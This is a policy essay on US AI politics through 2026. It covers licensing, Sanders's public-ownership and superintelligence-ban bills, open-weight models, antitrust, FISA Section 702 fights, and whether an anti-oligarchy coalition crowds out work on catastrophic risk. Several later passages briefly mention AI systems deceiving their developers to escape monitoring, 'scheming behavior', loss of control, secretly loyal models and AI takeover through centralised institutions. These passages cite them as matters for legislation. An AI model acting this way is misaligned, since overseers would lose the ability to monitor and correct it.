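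A remedy for one side's fear often makes the other side's fear worse, mainly because the state is usually what restrains a powerful company. An agency that can forbid a company to release a model also gains power over everyone who wanted to use the model. But if Congress abolishes the company's regulator, the company answers to fewer people.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose progressives worry twice as much about corporate power as about state power, so they give the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. Libertarians do the opposite. Each group judges a remedy by multiplying the change in each kind of power by the weight it gives that kind, then adding the results. A negative total means the group thinks the remedy reduces the danger.

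Licensing cuts corporate power by 3 and raises state power by 2. The weighted change in power is 2 × (−3) + 1 × 2 = −4 for progressives, who support licensing, and 1 × (−3) + 2 × 2 = +1 for libertarians, who oppose it. A warrant rule, which requires officials to get a judge's permission before searching people's messages, cuts state power by 2 and changes nothing else, so both groups gain from it.

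| Invented remedy | Corporate power | State power | Danger to progressives | Danger to libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | −3 | +2 | −4 | +1 |
| Warrant rule | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Licensing with tight limits on officials | −3 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Licensing plus warrant rule | −3 | 0 | −6 | −3 |

With these weights, both groups accept a cut in corporate power only if it is more than twice as large as the increase in state power. Ordinary licensing doesn't meet this condition, but it would if the law limited officials' discretion enough to halve the increase in state power. Both groups could also accept a package, but libertarians prefer the warrant rule alone (−4) to the package (−3), so they would agree to the package only if they couldn't get the warrant rule on its own. Progressives gain less from the warrant rule than from anything else in the table, so they may not put much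 effort into it.

Nobody can measure power in units like these, and the weights change when a new president takes office. Adding the two kinds of power also assumes they are separate, but a company can collect data that officials are not allowed to collect and then sell it to them. The illustration also leaves out security. A senator who mainly fears terrorists will see a warrant rule as a drawback, and that fear has often been decisive in Congress.

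### Where the groups stand

Positions on remedies are less clear-cut. Open-weight models, mentioned in the table below, are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

| Remedy | Whose power it would cut | Whose power it could raise | Main supporters | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | AI companies | Officials who grant licences | Sanders, Casar, Hawley | Libertarians, tech right |
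| Outside audits | AI companies | Regulators, but less than licensing | Obernolte and Trahan, in a deal that also froze state laws | Unions and consumer groups opposed that deal |
| 50 percent public ownership | Owners of AI companies | The president | Sanders | Conservatives, libertarians |
| Ban on superintelligence | Companies, and the state if the ban covers it | A new federal department | Sanders, Casar, signatories of the Pro-Human Declaration (in principle) | Trump, libertarians, tech right |
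| Open-weight models | Leading AI companies, officials | Anyone who misuses a model | Trump administration, many libertarians | Hawley, some Democrats, some safety advocates |
| Antitrust | Largest technology companies | Officials who choose the cases | Progressives, right-wing populists | The companies, most libertarians |
| Warrant rule and limits on data purchases | Police and intelligence agencies | Nobody obvious | Progressives, hard-right Republicans, libertarians | Intelligence officials, presidents and leaders of both parties |

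### Licensing and outside audits

Voters support a government check on AI models more than libertarian writers do. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters. In the poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. But a review could be anything from a safety report to a presidential veto, and a Republican who supports the first might oppose the second.

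The idea also has sponsors from both parties. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to let the Department of Energy test advanced systems before release, and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law. The usual objections are regulatory capture and, since the Fable case, political favouritism.

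Some of those objections are about officials' discretion. Londoño at Cato, for example, asked Congress for a narrow statute. A law could set out the tests in advance, give officials a deadline and let developers appeal to a court. In the invented numbers, these limits change licensing from +1 to −1 for libertarians. Many would still oppose licensing, because a later Congress could loosen the limits and keep the licence.

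Outside audits would add less to state power, since an auditor can expose a dangerous model without the authority to forbid it. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. If the government chose them instead, it would regain some of the discretion that libertarians dislike. Congress has not fairly tested support for audits, because the Obernolte and Trahan draft combined them with a freeze on state laws. Progressives who rejected the draft may have had no objection to the audits.

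### Sanders's plan for public ownership

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-off levy, payable in shares, on every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. A sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, would hold the shares and could never sell them. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value on payments to taxpayers and on programmes such as housing, education and health care.

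Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). Five percent of that is about $350 billion a year. He estimates that the first annual payment would be about $1,000 per person. If all of the roughly 340 million Americans received it, the payments would cost about $340 billion and leave almost nothing for the programmes. The money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

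Sharing AI wealth with the public has support well beyond the left. Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income. Sanders also wants the public to have control, so his proposed fund would get voting shares, which he said would let the public "stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

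A seven-member board would cast those votes, and the president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, which makes the plan very hard for a libertarian to accept. With half the votes, the board could block any shareholder decision, and it would need only a little help from other investors to choose the directors. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the administration had to threaten it in public. It could have applied pressure much more quietly if the president's appointees had held half of Anthropic's shares. Cappelletti calls the board an independent commission, but its independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency that Congress had designed to be independent.

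Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects from the right that the government would have an incentive to ensure the companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but the incentive would remain. Once every voter gets a yearly payment from AI profits, a politician has a reason to favor lenient safety rules for the companies and obstruct their new competitors. On the left, Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes in companies overlook the civic benefits.

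A fund without votes would be more acceptable to conservatives because it would spread the wealth without giving the president a direct say in how the companies behave. Libertarians would still object to the government taking half of a company. Sanders would lose the votes, which seem to be the part of the plan he cares about most.

### Banning superintelligence

The bill that Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would, if it worked, prevent any company executive or president from ever having a superintelligent system to use against everybody else. That ought to appeal to people who fear either one. The Pro-Human Declaration shows that prohibiting superintelligence can attract conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, at least as a principle.

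The bill to ban superintelligence would itself create a large new authority, the Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A licensing system would then require companies to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

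The bill's effect would depend heavily on how officials interpret its definitions. It bans systems that exceed human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing models can already deceive people, so a strict official could use that clause against a model that millions of people rely on, while a friendlier one could let it pass. Casar said on a press call that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a libertarian will want that written into the bill.

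Someone who fears the state will also ask whether the ban applies to government laboratories. If it covered only private companies, the Pentagon could end up with the most powerful AI in the country and no competitors.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, which makes it harder to dismiss as the work of people who don't understand AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had urged Trump to make a deal with China, but the group wanted "a more measured approach" than the ban. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from now on because "artificial" sounds fake, so the sponsors now have to explain that they don't want to ban all AI.

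### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights takes some power from its developer without giving any to a regulator. Users can keep running the model even if the company shuts down or changes its politics, and officials cannot make them return it. The idea already appeals to both parties. Biden's Commerce Department recommended in 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being, and Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged them in 2025.

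The opposition is bipartisan too. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta with concerns that criminals could misuse its LLaMA model, whose weights had leaked online. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, even if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. The illustration covers only the power of companies and the state, so it leaves out this danger.

Open weights also spread power less than they seem to. A company can publish its older models and keep its best one private, and running a large model still requires expensive computers, which a few firms own.

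In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht expects governments to resist decentralised AI. He says they have mostly let a technology spread out of their control when they didn't realise how important it was, as with the early internet, but they already know that AI is important. He thinks security officials will be the hardest to persuade, since they worry that a rival country will keep its AI centralised and win. He suggests separating civilian uses from military ones, but doubts that this will be easy, because a system that is good at automating office work and research is probably also useful to an army.

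### The antitrust alliance

Antitrust law appeals to people who distrust both companies and regulators because the government has to prove to a judge that a company broke the law, and it doesn't need to supervise every product afterwards. Progressives like Elizabeth Warren and populists like Josh Hawley have supported it for years, while most libertarians would rather wait for competitors to weaken dominant companies.

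The alliance had successes before 2025. Trump's first administration sued Google and Facebook, now Meta, in 2020, and Biden's administration continued both cases. In 2021 the Senate confirmed Lina Khan, a prominent critic of the large technology companies, to the FTC by 69 votes to 28. J.D. Vance later praised her work. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote a bill to stop the biggest platforms from favouring their own products. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the companies lobbied hard against it, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, never brought it to a floor vote.

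After Trump's return, populists won a senior antitrust appointment, but they couldn't protect the people doing the work. In March 2025 the Senate voted 78 to 19 to put Gail Slater, a former adviser to Vance, in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division. That July the department dismissed two of her deputies after an internal fight over a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly accused well-connected lobbyists of overriding the division's judgement. Slater left in February 2026.

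The courts also disappointed the alliance. The cases against Google and Meta continued through two changes of president, but neither led to a break-up. The judge in the Google search case let the company keep Chrome, partly because he thought AI chatbots had brought new competition. But he ordered Google to share some search data with rivals and barred it from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. In November 2025 another judge ruled that Meta was not a monopolist because it now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube.

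The judge's remedy in the Google search case came almost five years after the lawsuit was filed. That delay may be tolerable for a search engine, but an AI company that pulled far ahead of its competitors could become too powerful to challenge in much less time.

Antitrust also gives officials more discretion than its supporters tend to admit. In June 2025 the FTC approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic after Omnicom agreed not to join others in steering advertising away from publishers because of their politics. Conservatives could see this condition as protection against censorship, while libertarians could see it as officials using a merger to influence how private companies respond to speech. An administration could demand similar concessions from an AI company that wanted to buy a rival.

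### Limits on government surveillance

Votes on surveillance are the best evidence of what a left-right alliance can do against the state. In July 2013, Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican from Michigan, proposed to defund the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had recently revealed. Roll Call's *Amash NSA Push Falls Just Short After Spirited Debate* (2013) lists the Obama White House, the leadership of both parties and the conservative Heritage Foundation among his opponents. Amash lost by 205 votes to 217, so he would have won if seven members had switched sides.

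Democrats supported the amendment by 111 to 83, and Republicans opposed it by 134 to 94, according to The Hill's *House rejects effort to curb NSA surveillance powers, 205-217*. Most Democrats voted to restrain a president of their own party, which is good evidence that this fear doesn't always depend on who is in power. In *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*, FAS doubted that any intelligence programme could last long with 49 percent of the House against it. The bulk collection lasted two more years, until Congress ended it in 2015, after an appeals court had found it unlawful and just as the law behind it was expiring.

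Since then the argument has mostly been about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the government gets that message too, and the FBI can search for it without a warrant. In April 2024 progressives and members of the hard-right Freedom Caucus tried to require a warrant for these searches. *Fisa section 702 house votes to reauthorize warrant requirement*, on techyes.pages.dev, recounts that the amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The House then renewed the law by 273 to 147. This time, with Biden in the White House, 128 Republicans and only 84 Democrats supported the restriction.

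Many of the same people want to stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed a bill to do that in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, over the Biden administration's objections, but the Senate never voted on it. AI makes both measures more important because it can read everything that officials buy or collect.

### What happened to Section 702 in 2026

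The FISA surveillance law came up for renewal again in April 2026, and Republican rebels had enough votes to obstruct it. House leaders lost a vote on a five-year extension by 200 to 220, then failed by 197 to 228 to bring up an 18-month one, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority* (2026). The five-year version included a section on a "warrant requirement", but Roll Call reports that critics thought it changed nothing. The Daily Signal reported that Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, called the warrant reforms an "illusory Band-Aid", and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, also attacked the text.

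At the end of April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse but no warrant rule. To win over hardliners, Republican leaders agreed to merge it with a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said his chamber couldn't pass the combined bill (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026), and Congress extended the existing law by only 45 days. A real package can also fail because of its least popular part, even though packages may look good in the invented numbers.

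On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day. The privacy alliance can claim little credit for this result. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the bill needed a two-thirds majority, which meant 278 of the 416 votes cast. Even if all 19 Republican rebels had voted yes, it would have had only 217. Democrats defeated it, and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) shows that their leaders objected mainly to Bill Pulte, the Trump loyalist who was about to become acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a long-standing supporter of Section 702, compared giving Pulte the programme to putting a machine gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old".

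The collection didn't stop either, even though the alliance had blocked the law. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and under its March approval American companies must continue to hand over data until 17 March 2027.

By November Pulte had gone and Himes wanted the law back. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill before the new Congress meets. Himes, who is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, wanted to hurry, warning that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". But Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon who has fought for a warrant rule for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Twenty-seven groups, including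 the ACLU, signed a letter against using the defence bill (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled the question.

### Why broad agreement kept losing

Party leaders decide which text gets a vote, and when. Schumer could stop the antitrust bill by leaving it off the schedule. On surveillance, leaders can offer a weak reform in place of a strong one, or attach the issue to a bill that members feel they have to pass. A member who votes against Section 702 in the defence bill also votes against the military's budget, and opponents will use that vote in the next campaign. The rebels in each party are usually ordinary members who can't make these decisions, while the agencies' closest allies sit on, and often lead, the intelligence committees.

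Security agencies also know things that other people don't. Mike Johnson had criticized FBI abuses of Section 702 before he became Speaker of the House, and he said that confidential briefings then gave him a different perspective. In 2024 he voted against the warrant amendment, which needed one more vote to pass. The briefings may have been accurate, but the public can't check them, and neither could most of the people trying to change his mind.

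The agencies' public argument is less convincing than it sounds. The government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. That is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it doesn't show how much of the briefing depends on warrantless searches for Americans, the only part the rule would change. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, made a more relevant argument to Congress. He said it would be a mistake to demand a separate warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully, especially when it is looking for terrorists or spies.

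The agencies and their defenders can also argue that internal rules are restraining searches. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They rose to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of about a third that the intelligence director's office described as slight. Someone who fears concentrated power will reply that the officials who approve these searches work for the bureau that requests them, and that its next director could be less careful.

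Members of Congress also risk more blame for adding a warrant rule than for leaving it out. If terrorists attack after the rule passes, everyone who voted for it will have to explain why, whereas the victim of an abusive search may never find out about it. Presidents have the same incentive to oppose the rule, and they also get to use the search power. Obama and Biden both opposed the restrictions. Trump told Republicans to "KILL FISA" in 2024, but two years later he was asking Congress to renew it.

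Expiry dates have given the rebels their best leverage. They have rarely had the votes to change surveillance law, but it expires every few years, and leaders must then negotiate for the votes to renew it. Congress could set similar expiry dates on any power it gives officials over AI, which would let both sides reconsider a licensing law after a change of president. These provisions would need more careful drafting than Section 702, which allowed collection to continue for nine months after the law had lapsed.

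## Would a coalition against concentrated power help or crowd out work on catastrophic risk?

A coalition against concentrated power has not crowded out work on catastrophic risk so far. Since 2025, joint letters and bills with sponsors from both parties have covered loss of control more, meaning cases in which an AI system acts against its overseers and they cannot stop it. Recent accidents probably explain more of this increase than any coalition does. But many of the laws that opponents of oligarchy want would do nothing to keep AI under control, and Congress has not yet had to choose between limiting concentrated power and preventing loss of control.

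### Leicht's case against a movement

The fullest warning is Anton Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. It is about popular movements in general, not power concentration. But Leicht expected any such movement to recruit people through fear of job losses, anger about inequality and dislike of technology companies, because technical arguments about extinction had never caught on as a political platform.

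Leicht starts from the premise that useful AI policy keeps changing. A few years ago, campaigners might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. He thinks either demand would be unworkable now, because the right rules depend on things like how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models rather than train them.

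Movements can't change their demands quickly. Members judge success by specific goals, so a leader who drops one looks like a traitor. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people who agreed on little else. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way.

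Leicht therefore expects stronger causes to take over, leaving "an everything bagel of populist commitments". A politician who wants the movement's votes will choose whichever AI law is easiest to pass, whether or not it makes advanced AI safer. The writer Jasmine Sun saw something similar in Washington, and in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) she describes AI as a new justification for policies people already wanted, such as Bernie Sanders's tax on billionaires.

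Finally, Leicht argues that organised support looks manufactured. He credits the Senate's 99-1 vote against the moratorium to public opposition that reached senators through Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn, and thinks this opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as bought.

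The first two premises are strong objections to a movement with technical demands, but weaker objections to one that demands a procedure. A demand that independent auditors examine the most advanced systems doesn't go out of date when training methods change, and experts can revise the details. Campaigners can also count accidents, although the number could rise simply because companies report more of them.

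The Senate vote is weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. The margin exaggerated the opposition, and established groups organised much of it for their own reasons, without a single safety group bringing them together. This fits the alternative Leicht prefers, a mix of narrow organisations that each speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. An alliance of unions, churches and family-policy groups against concentrated power could also fit this description if each group had joined for its own reasons.

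In a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that public attention is good for stopping laws but bad for writing them. For rules that need precision, he would rather have officials, companies and experts reach a compromise before politicians start fighting over the subject. He admits that this delays the public's say and that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too".

That objection is especially serious for anyone who fears concentrated power, because a few insiders would set the rules for everyone else. The quiet approach has also produced fragile results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and with parts of the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was about to weaken and delay.

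### Leicht on dispersing power

Leicht objects to a mass movement, but he doesn't consider concentrated power a distraction. *The New AI Policy Frontier* (May 2025) discusses proposals to spread control of AI more widely, for instance by building systems that assist workers instead of replacing them. He points out that in many scenarios where AI escapes control, economic or political institutions break down along the way, so protecting them would help even if preventing catastrophe were the only goal. He concedes that this is no substitute for making AI systems reliable.

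He also expects the politics to be hard. Governments want control, and companies can earn more from AI that works alone. In chess, for example, teams of humans and computers beat the best programs only briefly before the humans became a burden. Voters may not help much either. Someone whose skills are losing value may prefer a secure income to working with an AI assistant and being constantly reminded how little they add. A coalition against oligarchs could easily win that income for them while leaving a few companies in control of the AI.

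### Is power concentration a second cause?

*AI safety can't afford a second cause* (2026) accepts that AI safety is political and distinguishes the politics its mission needs from the rest. It calls licensing, treaties and limits on computing power "load-bearing" because the movement can't reach its goals without them. It calls opinions about the Middle East, immigration or housing in San Francisco "hobby politics", and argues that each one makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who don't already agree.

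Only some measures against power concentration are essential to the essay's central aims. Those aims include preventing humanity's full disempowerment, and nearly everyone would be disempowered if a small group used AI to take permanent control. A rule against AI systems that secretly obey their maker is therefore essential, and so is a limit on who may command an automated army. Breaking up Google's advertising business is not, unless it changes who controls advanced AI.

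Campaign finance is a harder case. An advocate might argue that no safety law can pass while the industry's super PACs threaten the legislators who sponsor it, so limits on political spending are also necessary. But similar reasoning can make almost any cause look necessary, since every law depends on elections, courts and the press. A stricter test is whether the advocate would still spend the movement's time on the measure if its only benefit were reducing catastrophic risk.

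The essay's advice is compatible with discussing concentrated power. It recommends that safety organisations stay nonpartisan, that their public figures keep unrelated opinions to themselves, and that the movement find champions in both parties. It also calls for arguments that give each side "a native reason to care". Libertarians' fear of officials and progressives' fear of oligarchs could be such reasons. But these measures may not be enough to keep safety from becoming partisan. According to the essay, the fossil-fuel industry spent decades making climate change look like a left-wing cause, and AI companies could do the same to safety however carefully its advocates speak.

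Some evidence suggests that people can worry about more than one danger. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is mildly reassuring, but the dilution objection is about the reverse effect, that talk of other harms could reduce concern about catastrophe. And even if people can worry about several dangers, legislators and campaign staff have limited time to work on them.

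### Do experts need allies?

Alex McCoy, who runs outreach to the left for Humans First, thinks safety advocates will lose without allies. He told Transformer in spring 2026 that persuasion alone could never match the industry's money and influence, so advocates had to join groups that could lend them power. He regards jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that unaccountable billionaires want to concentrate power in their companies.

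John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks advocates must take "side roads" to bring people to that concern. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. Existential risk also came last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so there isn't much reason to expect it to draw large protests by itself.

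Sherman's career also illustrates the danger of this approach. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him to lead public engagement, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. The episode fits Leicht's warning that opponents will use a movement's worst moments against its most careful members. Radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but Leicht thinks the public is unlikely to do so here because the two groups may share donors.

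A coalition can guard against capture by recruiting people who support the same solution. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any reason for concern, provided they agree with its proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said the climate movement's many factions held together because they all wanted to limit warming. An alliance for mandatory audits could work that way, unlike one against "oligarchs", whose members haven't agreed on what should happen if they win.

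### Is unaccountable power the common cause?

Some advocates have argued since 2023 that nearly all of AI's dangers arise because a few companies can impose risks on everyone without their consent. In their view, it hardly matters whether AI is close to superintelligence or still makes stupid mistakes, because the same companies are responsible and the public should join together to slow them down in either case.

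Concentrated power is a good explanation of why companies can take risks that most people would reject, but reducing it wouldn't solve the technical problem of controlling AI systems. A laboratory under perfect democratic control could still build a system it couldn't control. Ten small companies might also race harder than three large ones. Public accountability gives people a way to stop development, but they still need to know when it should be stopped.

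Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, explains in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) why people who agree that AI is dangerous may still oppose each other. Some fear anarchy, in which terrorists or reckless companies get dangerous models, so they want central control. Others fear concentrated power, in which whoever controls AI is the danger, so they want to spread AI widely.

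Ngo associated the first picture with Democrats and the second with Republicans and Elon Musk. That division looks dated now that a Republican White House has restricted Anthropic's Fable model and Sanders has toured the country attacking oligarchs, although his remedies still rely on central control. Ngo also warned that centralising power over AI could make it easier for AI itself to take over. A system that gained control of the one institution in charge would face fewer rivals able to resist it. If that is right, concentrated power and loss of control are more closely connected than the dilution objection implies.

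As a bridge, Ngo proposes a system of checks and balances, modelled on the U.S. Constitution, that can restrain both dangerous developers and the officials who oversee them. He thinks an agency with a simple veto over new models would not be enough, but admits he doesn't know what the right design is. More generally, he asks safety advocates to think about political consequences before they act on a large scale, because well-intentioned movements can do damage. He cites environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which he argues made climate change worse.

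### Which laws would leave loss of control untouched?

Taxes on AI profits and payments to the public would do little to prevent loss of control. They might change who gets rich from AI, but a company could pay everything it owed without testing its models more carefully. Breaking up the largest companies wouldn't require the resulting companies to test more carefully either.

A law to protect jobs could worsen both catastrophic risk and the concentration of power. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht predicts that voters facing 10 percent unemployment would want to stop AI from spreading through the economy, which is different from stopping its development. If Congress banned AI agents from offices, developers could keep building stronger models and using them internally, where some of the most frightening accidents could happen. The OpenAI model in the Hugging Face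 incident was an internal one. The ban could also concentrate power, because only developers would be using the best systems.

The effect of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on catastrophic risk is less clear. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the bill in spring 2026. It would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep it from raising utility bills. A freeze might slow dangerous research by limiting computing power, but existing data centres would keep running. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticised the bill for never defining "safe" and for having no plan for an international treaty.

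The bill's launch also gave some support to Leicht's fear of capture. Sanders talked about extinction at length, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had recently accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Transformer called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition, but said joining the coalition might still be the only way to get extinction risk considered.

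### Which laws would address both?

A law could address both concerns if it covered the models companies use internally and let outsiders see what the companies do with them. Audits of those models could catch both runaway systems and secretly loyal ones. Whistleblower protections would also help, since an employee might be the first to notice either problem.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, comes fairly close to addressing both concerns. It defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control and "scheming behavior" (an AI system hiding its aims from its overseers), as well as significant erosion of civil liberties or economic competition. Hawley did not mention extinction in his NatCon speech that month, so a politician who talks mostly about a ruling class can still sponsor a bill about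 runaway AI. But "significant erosion" could mean almost anything, which would give officials the kind of discretion that libertarians fear.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote in July 2026, is more precise. Under the bill, a "critical safety incident" can be the theft of a model's weights, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But the bill excludes lawful activity by the federal government from the risks it covers, so it would not cover a president who used AI to entrench power by legal means. In this case, advocates who fear concentrated power have more reason to complain of being crowded out than advocates who fear runaway AI.

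### Has catastrophic risk gained or lost room?

Most of the important texts since 2025 have given more room to catastrophic risk. The Pro-Human Declaration of March 2026 devoted a section to concentrated power but also called for a prohibition on superintelligence. That September, Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, going much further than the data-centre bill. Roll Call reported that Sanders compared the possible damage from AI to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic. Casar leads the House progressives, so his sponsorship means the concern no longer depends on Sanders alone.

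A letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, is even better evidence that the original concern about catastrophic risk has survived. Its 20 signatory organisations include Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaign against corporate power, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that the most advanced systems "present substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They called for mandatory government standards and independent audits, and mentioned further protections for children only as also deserving attention. They supported these safety demands with an argument about power, saying that companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. But safety organisations were well represented among the signatories, and the Institute for Family Studies was the only prominent conservative group.

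A coalition probably wasn't the main reason for the change. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) connects that month's activity to public warnings from current and former staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems. Solender notes that the parties cooperate most often after a crisis. Catastrophic risk might well have reached Congress that autumn even without a campaign against oligarchs.

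The coalition may still have affected who responded. Hawley, Casar and Public Citizen were all in conflict with large companies before they took up catastrophic risk. That may have made them more willing to believe the warnings, though nobody can tell what they would have done otherwise.

Letters and new bills are also a weak test of crowding out, because adding loss of control to a list of concerns doesn't require dropping anything else. Crowding out becomes a danger when sponsors have to give something up to win votes. Leicht expects environmental and labour groups to win such trade-offs because they have more members and bigger lobbies. None of these safety bills has become law, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act before the election.

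The next Congress could provide the first real test. In November, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that members of both parties had organised to write a safety law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that pending bills cover subjects from copyright to kill switches. Leicht will have been right about which causes win if negotiators keep the protections for artists and children but drop the audits of models that companies use internally.
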